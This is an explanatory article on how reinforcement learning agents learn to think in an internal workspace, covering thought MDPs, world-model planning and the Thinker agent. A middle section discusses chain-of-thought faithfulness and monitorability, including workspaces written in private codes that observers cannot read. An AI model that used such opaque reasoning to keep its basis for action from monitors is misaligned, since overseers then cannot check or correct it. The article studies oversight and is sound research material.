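# Learned Reasoning in an Internal Workspace: Training, Behaviour and Transparency

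## Thinking treated as a kind of action

Learned reasoning in an internal workspace is an approach in machine learning in which an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns to change some working material of its own before it acts on the world. The material may be an imagined game, a block of text, or the activations of a neural network (the numbers its units pass to one another). Changing it brings no direct reward and helps only if the agent then acts better. On this view, an agent can learn to think by trial and error, as it might learn to steer or play chess. The basic vocabulary therefore comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of learning.

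### The real board and the spare board

A chess player might have two boards, one for the real game and a spare for trying out moves. The opponent ignores anything played on the spare board.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual reinforcement learning loop, in which the agent observes the current state and selects an action at each time step, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. If we leave out the spare board for now, the player's state is the position on the real board, an action is a move, and the new state is the position after the opponent's reply. The reward is a number, say 1 for a win and 0 at all other times. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.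 Nobody tells the player which moves were right, so after a win in forty moves the learning algorithm has to spread the credit over all forty, including any blunders.

The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$v_\pi(s) = E[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$$

Here $v_\pi(s)$ is the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, $E$ is the average over chance events, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win ten steps away is worth about 0.35.

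The spare board is a workspace, meaning internal state that the agent can change by thinking and use in later choices. A move on the real board is an environment action, while a move on the spare board is a thought action, since it changes only the workspace and earns no reward. A single policy takes both boards as input and selects the next action from the combined list. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) already separates the agent's internal state from the state of the world, and its agent updates that internal state using its own last action as well as the latest observation. A thought action affects later choices only through that update.

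A player who cares only about winning has reason to use the spare board when the better chance of winning outweighs the delay. Suppose that moving at once wins half the time, while trying one line first raises the chance to 70%. If each trial takes one time step, and each step multiplies the value of a win by 0.9, one trial gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which beats 0.5. A second trial that raises the chance to 75% gives 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61, so the player should stop after one. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the discounting of the game itself, which is the same in each case.) Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, build a formal model of thought actions around this trade-off.

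### Hand-written search and silent computation

A program can try out moves on a spare board without having learned how. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, where a programmer writes the whole procedure in advance. The program keeps a tree of positions it has examined. In each round it walks down the tree, preferring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position and estimates its value by playing the game out quickly or by using a neural network. It then adds that estimate to the average score of every position along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move that came out best. The procedure has no natural stopping point, as Hanna and Corrado point out, and common practice is to let it search for as long as the application allows.

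With learned thinking, the trained policy determines which line to try, how far to follow it, when to stop and how to interpret the result. This could let the agent spend effort only where it is useful. The drawback is that the contents of the workspace no longer have a guaranteed meaning. The programmer defines what a visit count in a search tree means, but nobody defines what a knight on the spare board stands for once a policy has learned its own way of using it. Many programs mix the two approaches by placing a learned network inside a hand-written search, so it helps to ask of each part of the procedure whether a person wrote it or training produced it.

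Thinking as a chosen action also differs from computation that a network does automatically. A network that takes in a position and outputs a move does a lot of arithmetic in between, and some of it may amount to looking ahead. Hanna and Corrado cite work on networks that learned this kind of planning with no model of the game to consult. They set it apart from their own subject because the thinking there is part of how the policy computes its choice, not something the policy chooses to do. A comparable case is a player who looks at the real board and sees the move. The player may well have a plan but never decided to make one, and an onlooker can't watch the planning because it isn't played out on a spare board.

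### From memory bits to a computer on call

An early version of the idea was meant for remembering rather than planning. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied agents that cannot see everything relevant to their next move. In chess, for example, a player may not castle (a joint move of king and rook) once the king has moved, but a king that has moved and returned looks exactly like one that never left. A player with no memory could leave a coin on the spare board as a reminder. Peshkin and colleagues compare external memory to a grocery list or a string around a finger. They gave their agent a few bits of it, fed those bits back to the agent along with each observation, and added actions that set or clear them.

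Their main test problem is a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. One bit of memory is enough to solve the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left until it collects its reward. The agent has to learn this rule from the reward.

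Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to add memory actions. The designer can add them to the list of ordinary actions, in which case each change to the memory takes a time step. Or the designer can pair every ordinary action with every possible memory setting, which lets the agent change its memory and act in the same step but multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$ for $L$ bits of memory. They usually prefer the first method because it requires fewer actions, and they note that leaving memory actions undiscounted removes most of its disadvantage.

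In a small version of the task with five locations, both learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, settled on the shortest trip of nine steps in most runs, though a few runs found it and later lost it. Their results differed when the researchers added a second loading point that brought a punishment. SARSA spread the penalty over every choice leading up to the mistake and failed to settle on a good policy. VAPS assigned more of the penalty to the unusual choice that had caused the mistake, and it consistently came close to the best policy. This difference matters for learned thinking in general because a useful thought and a later mistake share the same delayed reward, so a crude learning rule will penalize the thought as well as the mistake.

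The cart's bit is still memory more than deliberation, because it preserves a fact that the cart once observed and can no longer see. Hanna and Corrado separate the two by modelling an agent that already sees everything relevant, so a thought action can help only by changing what the agent does with that information.

*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) moves closer to deliberation by giving the agent a world model to consult, a learned predictor of what the agent will observe after a given action. The world model and the smaller controller that chooses the agent's actions are both recurrent networks, meaning their activations carry over from one time step to the next. Training alternates between the two. The world model learns to predict and compress everything the agent has experienced so far, then its weights stay fixed while the controller learns from reward.

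Controllers of this general kind date back to 1990. The early ones used the world model as a substitute for the world, practising on rollouts, which are sequences of imagined actions and their predicted results. Schmidhuber objects that this works well only where the world is close to deterministic, and that even there the agent must simulate entire futures one time step at a time, while people skip to the few events that matter. His 2015 design therefore adds trainable connections from the controller to the world model and back. Before or while acting, the controller can send any pattern of activations into the world model and read the output. It can also temporarily disconnect the world model from the senses and use it only for thinking. The player with the spare board no longer has to play out legal games on it. The player could set up three pieces to check whether an ending is won, or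 use any private arrangement that happened to call up a useful association.

Schmidhuber's case for the design rests on algorithmic information theory, which measures how much one program helps in finding another by the length of the shortest program that turns the first into the second. If a short program can turn what the world model already contains into a good controller, finding that program should be much quicker than finding a controller from scratch. He gives the example of a world model that has learned from videos of people putting toys in boxes, and a controller that must get a robot with quite different arms to do the same job. The argument holds only if the world model contains a lot of relevant information, the connections give quick access to it, and the controller is small by comparison. Schmidhuber reports no experiments, and he allows that a controller may find the world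 model too hard to exploit and learn to ignore it. The controller's queries can also be hard for an observer to interpret, because they are made of raw activations and need not resemble a move, a picture or a sentence.

In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy sketched a scheme called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can ask an ordinary computer to run any program for a limited time. The agent has built-in knowledge that these computations give consistent answers. Its hypotheses about the world can be partial, for instance that some physical process behaves like the output of a certain program. In the usual theory the agent either considers a hypothesis or doesn't, whereas here it decides which programs are worth running and when, which Kosoy saw as a better way to manage limited computing power.

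Kosoy's central example can be put in terms of chess. A few games are enough to teach a player the rules, and the rules define a short program that judges any endgame by trying every line to the end. That program is correct but very slow. A thick book of endgame verdicts would give the same answers at once, but nobody could learn it entry by entry from playing games. The player can instead spend free evenings checking that the book agrees with the slow method. That agreement is a purely mathematical fact, so learning it takes no further games, and afterwards the player can act on the book. Thinking can therefore improve action even when it brings in no new observation. Kosoy expected the scheme to support better guarantees on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but she called it half-baked and had not worked out the details.

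### Causal dependence, faithfulness and monitorability

If the player has learned to use the spare board, a spectator may hope to learn something by watching it. Three properties bear on that hope:

- Causal dependence is the degree to which changing the workspace's content changes the agent's later action.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which the content, read at face value, states the real basis of the action.
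- Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of the agent's behaviour by reading the workspace.

Each of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose the player uses a private code in which a bishop in the corner means "attack on the left". Moving the bishop changes the real move, so causal dependence is high. But taken at face value, the position is nonsense, and a spectator who doesn't know the code can't predict anything from it.

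Or say the player settles on a sacrifice by studying the real board, and only then lays out on the spare one, quite accurately, the twenty-move line that settled it. The display is faithful. Rearranging the pieces would change nothing, because the decision came first, and a beginner who wants to know whether the sacrifice is sound cannot tell from it. (A grandmaster perhaps could. Monitorability is always relative to an observer and a question.)

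Finally, suppose the player shuffles the spare pieces before every gamble. The arrangement means nothing and has no effect on the move, but a regular opponent soon learns to predict the gamble from the shuffling. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a language system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights help users make better decisions but have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

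Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge relies on a program's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend, and a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome. They argue that human approval cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

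*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of monitorability for chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate matter. Because the measures are designed around a human reader, the score is a lower bound on what a better monitor might extract.

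There is some evidence that faithfulness and monitorability can occur separately in real models. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model look for security flaws in code. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given concept from a network's activations, to find where the model represented "this code has a vulnerability". Suppressing that signal changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals of the same kind. So the stated reasoning had at least some link to the computation behind the answer, though the statistical evidence is borderline. A jury of three other language models then graded the same model's analyses. It gave exactly the right grade only 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Lack of information does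 not explain this result, because the jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger jury might do better.

In Li and colleagues' other experiment, a misleading hint attributed to an expert pushed the model towards a wrong answer. A monitor that read the model's reasoning sorted all 22 test cases correctly into swayed and unswayed, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the network failed, which left the faithfulness of the reasoning unverified. Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the one above because it requires the network's internal encoding of a reasoning step to help cause the output. They did not test whether the answer depends on the written text, a separate question that controlled edits to the text could address.

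Three questions therefore apply to any agent that has learned to use a workspace. How did training produce the thinking, and did it reward the thoughts themselves or only the actions that followed? Does the workspace's content cause the action, so that editing it changes what the agent does? What can a reader learn from the workspace that they couldn't learn from the action alone?

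## When reinforcement learning produces thinking: the thought MDP

Thinking takes time and earns no reward of its own, so it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning would produce it. Hanna and Corrado study this question for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent adjusts its policy from experience and has no world model. They conclude that thinking appears when the starting policy already contains useful behaviour that a thought can switch on. Under their assumptions, thinking is also temporary, because a fully trained agent acts without thinking first. If real networks worked this way, long enough training would remove the thoughts that an observer could read.

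### Thought states and thought actions

The standard formal description of the reinforcement learning loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of environment states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting what comes next. Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP adds three items to the list:

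$$\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma, T, C, p_T \rangle$$

$T$ is the set of thought states, the possible contents of the workspace. $C$ is the set of thought actions. The thought transition function $p_T$ maps the current environment state, thought state and chosen thought action to the next thought state.

A single policy takes both the environment state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$ as input. At each step it picks either an environment action from $A$, which leaves $\tau$ unchanged, or a thought action from $C$, which leaves $s$ unchanged.

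We can think of such a policy as a set of ordinary policies, one for each thought state. For example, the agent might tend to attack in one thought state and defend in another, and a thought action switches it between the two policies.

The analysis rests on three stated assumptions:

- Thought transitions are deterministic, so the same thought in the same situation always has the same result. This is true of language models, where each word the model chooses simply joins the text.
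- Rewards are never negative. Otherwise the agent might think only to put off a punishment. (The printed formula has rewards strictly above 0, but the assumption's title and the paper's own examples, which pay nothing on most steps, call for 0 or more.)
- From every state the agent has some chance of reaching a positive reward. Without this, thinking and acting could both be worth 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

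Hanna and Corrado also treat each thought as a full time step, so it discounts later rewards as much as a move does, and they keep the environment's state fixed while the agent thinks.

### Why an optimal agent never thinks

No optimal policy for a thought MDP ever takes a thought action (Proposition 4 in their paper). To prove this, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return an agent can get from state $s$ without thinking.

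1. Thoughts change neither the world nor the rewards. A policy that thinks therefore produces some course of environment actions with pauses in it, and when rewards are never negative, pauses cannot raise its value. So no policy earns more than $V^*(s)$.
2. A policy that takes the best environment action in every state, whatever its thought state, earns exactly $V^*(s)$.
3. A policy that thinks first earns at most $\gamma V^*(s)$. Since a positive reward is within reach, $V^*(s)$ is above 0, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\gamma V^*(s)$ is strictly less than $V^*(s)$.

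Hanna and Corrado argue by contradiction instead. If an optimal policy thought $k$ times in some state before acting, its value there would be $\gamma^k$ times the value of the thought state it ended up in, and it could do better by taking the same action immediately. (The agent would also have to copy over its later choices, because acting leaves it in the original thought state.)

This is consistent with the example of the chess player whose chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% after trying a line on the spare board. That player gained by thinking only because they couldn't find the better move without it. Proposition 4 assumes a policy that works like a table with one entry for every position. A player with such a policy can already have the right move in the table, in which case trying the line first wastes time.

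### Why a learning agent may think on the way there

To see how thinking can arise during training, Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised procedure that nearly all model-free algorithms approximate. It alternates two steps. Evaluation computes $v_\pi(s,\tau)$, the value of following the current policy $\pi$ from each combination of states. Improvement then picks, in each combination, the action $x$ with the highest score:

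$$q_\pi(s,\tau,x)=\begin{cases} r(s,x)+\gamma\,E[v_\pi(s',\tau)] & \text{if } x \text{ is an environment action}\\ \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') & \text{if } x \text{ is a thought action}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next environment state and $\tau'$ is the next thought state. The score assumes that the agent takes action $x$ once and then goes back to its old policy. An environment action therefore gets credit for one good move followed by the old behaviour, while a thought action gets credit for all the behaviour that the old policy produces from the new thought state.

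To prove Theorem 5, suppose the agent currently acts in $(s,\tau)$, and the improvement step replaces that action with a thought leading to $\tau'$. The old action's score is $v_\pi(s,\tau)$, and the thought must score higher to replace it, so $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, $v_\pi(s,\tau')$ must be greater than $v_\pi(s,\tau)$. Policy improvement thus selects a thought only if the new thought state is worth more than the old one under the agent's current policy. With a discount of 0.9, it has to be worth at least 11% more, and the thought must also score higher than every other environment action.

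An agent with the same habits in every thought state therefore never starts to think under exact policy iteration, because no thought state is ever worth more than another. Hanna and Corrado illustrate the opposite case with a corridor of ten states and a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states, and initially it always walks left, away from the goal, in $\tau_0$ and always walks right in $\tau_1$. The discount factor is 0.9.

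Take an agent in $\tau_0$, four moves from the goal. Going straight there brings the reward on the fourth move, so it is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Switching to $\tau_1$ first adds a step, which gives $0.9^4 = 0.656$. The starting habit never reaches the goal and is worth 0. Working through the rounds of policy iteration for this state gives the following scores, if we let the agent keep its current choice in a tie:

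| Round | Score for moving right | Score for thinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.656 | think |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.656 | think (tie) |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.656 | think (tie) |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.656 | move right |

In round 1, moving right is worthless because the old habit would turn the agent around one step later, whereas thinking corrects the entire walk at once. By round 2, the agent would think in the next state along, so it can think now or one move later, and the two choices score the same. Meanwhile, the habit of walking right without thinking spreads back from the goal by one state per round. Once it covers the three states between this one and the goal, thinking no longer improves the walk and only delays the agent.

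The paper's plots of the corridor fit this pattern. After one round, the agent thinks and then walks to the goal. After four, it goes straight there from nearby states but still thinks in distant ones. After ten, it never thinks. An observer who learned in round 1 that a switch to $\tau_1$ means the agent is about to head for the goal would no longer see that switch after round 10, although the agent then reaches the goal from every state.

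### How long to think, and how to find a good thought

Corollary 8 extends Theorem 5 to several thoughts in a row. If policy improvement selects a thought leading from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ and another from $\tau'$ to $\tau''$, then $\tau''$ is worth more than $\tau'$, which is worth more than $\tau$. Each thought improves the policy at the agent's current position, which is why Hanna and Corrado compare thinking to search, although the model includes no lookahead.

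The agent stops thinking when the benefit of another thought no longer makes up for the delay, just as the chess player stopped after one line because a second would have added too little.

Stopping at the first thought that isn't worthwhile on its own is safe only if the gains shrink as thinking continues. Otherwise, as Salla and Stepputtis (2026) point out for a related design in *Learning When to Think*, a later gain can justify continuing past an unhelpful step.

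Policy iteration also computes every value exactly, whereas a real agent has to stumble on a reward before it can learn anything from it. Proposition 7 covers this problem for tasks where the only reward is for reaching a goal. Let $p_0$ be a lower bound on the chance that the agent reaches the goal with its $\tau_0$ habits, and $p_1$ the same for its $\tau_1$ habits. Let $p_c$ be a lower bound on the chance that the starting policy takes the thought action that switches from $\tau_0$ to $\tau_1$. Thoughts make the goal easier to find if

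$$p_c \cdot p_1 > p_0$$

Suppose the default habits succeed once in 1,000 tries and the better ones half the time. If the agent tries the switch once in 100 episodes, that is enough to make learning easier, because 0.01 × 0.5 is 0.005, which is higher than the default success rate of 0.001. Trying it once in 1,000 episodes gives only 0.0005, which is too low. Learning is "easier" in the sense that the condition lowers an upper bound on the effective horizon, a measure of how hard a task is for this kind of learning. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic.

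All three numbers describe the policy before training. A good set of habits is no use if the agent almost never has the thought that activates it.

### Language models as starting policies

Hanna and Corrado fit a language model into this scheme by counting a piece of output as an environment action if it affects how a checker scores the response, and as a thought action otherwise. The thought state is all the unscored text so far.

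They tested whether a better thought state raises the value of the starting policy in 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Tulu 2, Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. The task was to add five four-digit numbers. The "no thinking" prompt ended at the equals sign:

5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 =

The "thinking" prompt continued with the partial sums:

5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 = 8599 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 = 13536 + 6482 + 6850 = 20018 + 6850 =

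Across 1,000 prompts of each kind, every model did better with the longer kind. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.06% to 96.1%, and Llama-2-7b from 0% to 48.8%. The smallest gain was Tulu-2-7b's, from 0.3% to 28.5%.

The researchers wrote those partial sums, and they were all correct. The longer prompt left only two numbers to add. The test therefore shows how much a good workspace helps these models, which is the condition in Theorem 5, but not that they can write one. In the notation of Proposition 7, it suggests that $p_1$ is high but does not measure $p_c$. Hanna and Corrado did not then train these models with reinforcement learning, so their claim that the models are primed to learn thinking is a prediction. How much such training adds to a pretrained model's existing abilities needs separate evidence.

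Other experiments fit the idea that reward draws out thinking habits a model already has. Some language models can answer either with or without a separate block of reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports on three such models, trained with reinforcement learning while the reasoning block was off. As accuracy rose, the answers became longer and more reflective, and the models' activations moved towards those of the thinking mode. This shift covered 56% of the distance between the two modes in the largest model (8 billion parameters) and 21% in the smallest (1.7 billion). The correlation doesn't prove that the shift caused the gain in accuracy.

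Poor thoughts should have the opposite effect, and some evidence supports this. Li et al., in *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), trained models that handle both images and text. On visual perception tasks, training without thinking worked as well as training with it, or better. Models with limited abilities struggled to write useful reasoning, and thinking made their training less effective. In a pilot study, models that could learn whether to think came to do so or not depending on their ability. This is roughly what Theorem 5 would predict for a model whose thoughts don't lead to better outcomes.

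Developers can also prepare the starting policy deliberately. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, take models that have learned long reasoning from examples and add a training stage that discards the thinking text. They then use the resulting models as the starting point for ordinary reasoning training.

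### Making thoughts useful in a gridworld

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text before any reinforcement learning. Hanna and Corrado suspect that both this earlier training on many tasks and a way for the agent to change its own internal state to call up what it learned matter here. They built a small non-language example with both.

The agent can move in four directions on a 5×5 grid or output one of the letters A, B and C, which have no effect on the grid. It first learned by imitating a demonstrator that had a 25% chance at each step of drawing a new letter at random and changing course. After an A the demonstrator headed for the bottom right corner, and after a B for the top left. The agent's network, a transformer like those in language models, takes in the whole history of the episode, including the letters the agent has output. After this imitation phase the agent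 wandered back and forth between the corners, apparently changing its plans at random.

In the second phase, the agent had to go to the bottom right corner and then to the top left, with a reward of 1 for completing the trip and 0 otherwise. This task, labelled C, was not part of the first phase. Hanna and Corrado compared four versions of the agent, which differed in whether they had gone through the first phase and whether they could output letters.

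The version with both the first phase and the letters learned much faster than the rest. The two that skipped the first phase learned nothing, because they never found the reward and the letters had no meaning to them. The version with the first phase but no letters learned slowly, which surprised the researchers. They traced this to the agent's own moves, which were working as cues. After two or three moves down in a row, the agent tended to continue to the bottom right corner. These cues were harder to discover than a single letter.

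Thought actions made up about 30% of the successful version's steps at the start of the second phase. This share fell during training and levelled off at about 15%, which is about two thought actions in an efficient episode of 14 steps. One trained agent output the letter A, walked to the bottom right, output the letter B and walked to the top left.

Someone reading those letters could tell where the agent was going next, because the demonstrator had given each letter a fixed meaning. There is also direct evidence that the letters affected the agent's behaviour. Before the second phase, the agent was more likely to succeed when Hanna and Corrado forced it to output A at the start and B on reaching the first corner. When they also blocked it from outputting letters on all other steps, it succeeded in virtually every episode. But an observer who watched only for letters would have missed how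 the version without them steered itself.

Proposition 4 allows no letters to remain, but two did, and the experiment doesn't show whether a longer run would have removed them. The experiment used only five trials of each version on a tiny grid, so it works best as a demonstration that thinking can emerge this way outside language.

### When thinking outlasts training

Thinking disappears in the corridor because the policy there can store the right move for every state. A real network does a limited amount of computation for each action. If it can't work out the best action in one pass, no amount of training will give it the policy that Proposition 4 describes, and the best policy it can represent may well be one that thinks.

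Qwen2.5-7B's results in the addition test can be used to estimate how much delay thinking could justify. Suppose a model could write the partial sums itself, and each word or fragment it wrote reduced the remaining value of a correct answer by 1%. Raising accuracy from 5.06% to 96.1% would still be worth the delay for up to 292 fragments.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the optimality result for a limited set of policies. They consider policies that are Blackwell optimal, meaning optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. For tasks with a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, such a policy has the highest success rate available in the set, and among the policies with that success rate it takes the fewest steps to succeed. The reason is visible in an approximation of the discounted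 value, where $P$ is the chance of success and $L$ the average length of a successful attempt:

$$P\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, length comes to matter only when success rates are equal. Training should then shorten reasoning to the shortest length that keeps accuracy at its maximum. That length is zero only if some policy in the set can reach the same accuracy without thinking.

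The experiments discounted only the reasoning text, not the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average response from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct fell from 218 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. On the harder MATH problems, it fell from 491 to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. More than a fifth of the text was therefore dispensable, though most of it remained after training.

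This result partly reflects how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount, since they used the strongest one that preserved accuracy in training. In a separate sweep with a smaller model, stronger discounts shortened responses further and could reduce accuracy. They also warn that if the policy changes too fast it can collapse, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. Thinking can therefore also disappear before the network can do without it. To guard against collapse, they penalise large departures from a recent copy of the model.

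Salla and Stepputtis provide evidence from outside language. Their agent encodes the current situation as a list of numbers, refines that list up to eight times, and can stop and act after any pass. Training treats the stopping point and the action as one decision, so later reward reinforces both, while a penalty discourages extra passes. Across twelve tasks, mostly simulated robotics and navigation, the trained agent used 3.3 passes on average, although it could have stopped after one.

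On the nine tasks where the agent beat a fixed-length network tuned for the same limit, cutting the decisions with the most passes to one pass each lowered reward by 0.089 on average, compared with 0.043 for cutting the same number of decisions at random. But the targeted cuts also removed more passes, and the difference shrank to 0.012 when both kinds of cut removed the same amount of computation. On the cube-picking task, a network that always made four passes scored 0.491, and the adaptive agent, which averaged about 3.5, scored 0.493. The evidence for extra computation is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting the agent choose where to use it.

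The other assumptions of the thought MDP also affect whether thinking survives, and what a reader would find in the workspace if it does:

- Deterministic thoughts make little difference. With random thought transitions the world would still ignore the agent's thoughts, and thinking would still cost time.
- Negative rewards can keep thinking alive as procrastination. At a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten thoughts. Such an agent could fill its workspace with text that has no bearing on what it does.
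- If no reward is within reach, the agent may think or act indefinitely with nothing at stake, so the content of its thoughts could be arbitrary.
- The cost of time matters a great deal. Hanna and Corrado suggest that if a thought takes $1/k$ of the time of a move, the discount for it should be $\gamma^{1/k}$. With $k = 10$, thinking first in the corridor example would be worth 0.721, against 0.729 for going straight to the goal. With no discount at all, as in the baseline training runs of Ayoub and colleagues, thinking costs nothing and an optimal policy may keep doing it. The same is true of an agent that can think and move in the same step, an alternative that Hanna and Corrado mention for tasks in real time.
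- If the world moves on while the agent thinks, the result no longer applies. A self-driving car could lose far more than a discount by pausing, while in other settings waiting might help.
- Agents that cannot see everything relevant may need their workspace permanently. The cart that stores whether it is loaded in one bit of memory cannot do its job without that bit, however well trained it is.

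Large language models can do only limited computation per step, and taking more time carries little penalty. Both conditions favour thinking that lasts. But a thought can be useful even if its text doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

### Revising a candidate action

Serial Markov chain reasoning, an earlier design, makes thinking part of every decision. *Policy Gradient With Serial Markov Chain Reasoning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2022) applies it to simulated robots, where an action is a set of continuous values such as the forces on each joint. The agent starts with a candidate action, and a network repeatedly revises it based on the current state and the latest candidate. The agent acts only after these revisions.

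Each revision is partly random, so the candidate actions form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. Under mild conditions the chain settles into a stable distribution, where further revisions no longer change each action's probability. This distribution is the agent's policy. During training, a second network estimates the long-term reward of each candidate, and the algorithm adjusts the revision network so that the chain settles on candidates with high estimates.

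To decide when to stop, the agent runs several chains side by side from different starting candidates and compares the spread of actions within each chain with the spread between chains. It keeps revising until the two nearly match, then picks one of the candidates at random. It takes the starting candidates from recent decisions, which reduces the number of revisions it needs because a good action a moment ago is often close to a good action now.

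Repetition also makes up for the network's inability to express more than one cluster of similar actions in a single pass. In small test problems with several equally good targets, a standard single-pass policy either stuck to one target or often chose poor actions in between, while the chain visited all the targets about equally often. On two control tasks, Cetin and Celiktutan replaced the stopping rule with a fixed number of revisions. More revisions improved performance, but the flexible rule did as well as a fixed number three times its average. Difficult tasks, such as controlling a humanoid body, generally took the most revisions.

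In a thought MDP, the agent has to learn that thinking is worth the time, and it can later learn that it isn't. Cetin and Celiktutan's agent doesn't decide how long to think. A hand-written statistical test ends each round of thinking, and delay doesn't reduce the reward, so training doesn't push the agent to act at once. The Thinker agent doesn't decide how long to think either, since it thinks for a fixed number of steps before each move and learns only how to use them.

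The workspace's contents are also easier to identify here than in most learned designs, because every candidate is an action the robot could take. An observer can list the options the agent went through, but not its reasons for moving from one to the next. Changing the candidate the agent finally picks changes what the robot does, but changing an early candidate makes almost no difference if enough revisions follow, because the distribution of a settled chain doesn't depend on where it started.

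## Learning to plan inside a learned world model: the Thinker agent

Cetin and Celiktutan's robots revise an action many times before acting, but they never predict what would happen after it. An agent with a world model can make such predictions. Thinker (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) plays out moves in a learned model of a game before it makes each real move. The researchers fixed how many moves it imagines and what information it gets back about them. It learned through reinforcement learning which moves to try and how to use the results.

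### The Imagination-Based Planner

Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, had already built an agent that learns both when to imagine and what to imagine. It has four parts:

- The manager chooses at each step between acting and imagining. If it chooses to imagine, it also picks the state to start from.
- The controller proposes an action.
- The imagination is a world model that predicts the next state and reward. (If the manager has chosen to act, the action goes to the real environment instead.)
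- The memory is a recurrent network that adds each real or imagined result to a running summary, which the manager and the controller receive at the next step.

If the manager always starts from the real state, the agent compares possible next actions. If it always starts from the last imagined state, the agent follows a single sequence of actions further ahead. When the manager can use either starting point, the agent builds a tree of imagined states.

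The world model learns from real experience to predict the next state. The controller and memory learn by backpropagation through the world model. The algorithm calculates how a slightly different action would have changed the final result and adjusts the network accordingly. The manager learns by trial and error, and its reward includes a penalty for each imagined step.

In the main test, the agent could use up to three bursts of thrust to steer a spaceship to its mothership, past five planets whose gravity bent its path. It did better when it could imagine more actions. When Pascanu and colleagues raised the penalty for imagining, the agent imagined less and its results got worse, and at a high enough penalty it stopped imagining. Imagining a branching tree of actions worked better than imagining a single sequence, which worked better than looking only one action ahead. In a second test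 on small mazes, the tree-building agent's average reward was roughly 25% closer to the best possible than that of either simpler strategy. But the mazes used a perfect simulator, so they didn't test whether the agent could plan well despite its own prediction errors.

Chung and colleagues point to several gaps in this design. Backpropagation through the world model suits continuous actions such as thrust, but not discrete ones. The agent also gets only the predicted states, with no estimate of how good they are or what it would probably do next. Nobody had shown that the design worked with a learned model in a complex environment.

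*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has a different limitation. Its agent learns to interpret imperfect predictions, but it generates them by a fixed rule. It imagines one rollout for each possible first move, and its current policy chooses the later moves.

### Nineteen imagined moves and a real one

For Thinker, Chung and colleagues combined the game and the world model into one larger environment, in which any reinforcement learning algorithm can train an agent. They used IMPALA, a standard method that trains one output of the network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

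Each real move takes $K$ steps, and $K$ is usually 20:

1. The world model starts from the current real state, which is the root of a tree.
2. On each of the first 19 steps, the agent outputs a game move and a yes-or-no choice about resetting. The world model predicts the result of the move. After a reset the next imagined move starts from the root, and otherwise it continues from the predicted state.
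3. After five imagined moves in a row, the program forces a reset.
4. On the 20th step, the agent outputs a move and the game carries it out.

The depth limit exists because prediction errors build up. If each predicted step had an independent 95% chance of being right, a five-step rollout would be entirely right 77% of the time, and a 20-step rollout only 36% of the time.

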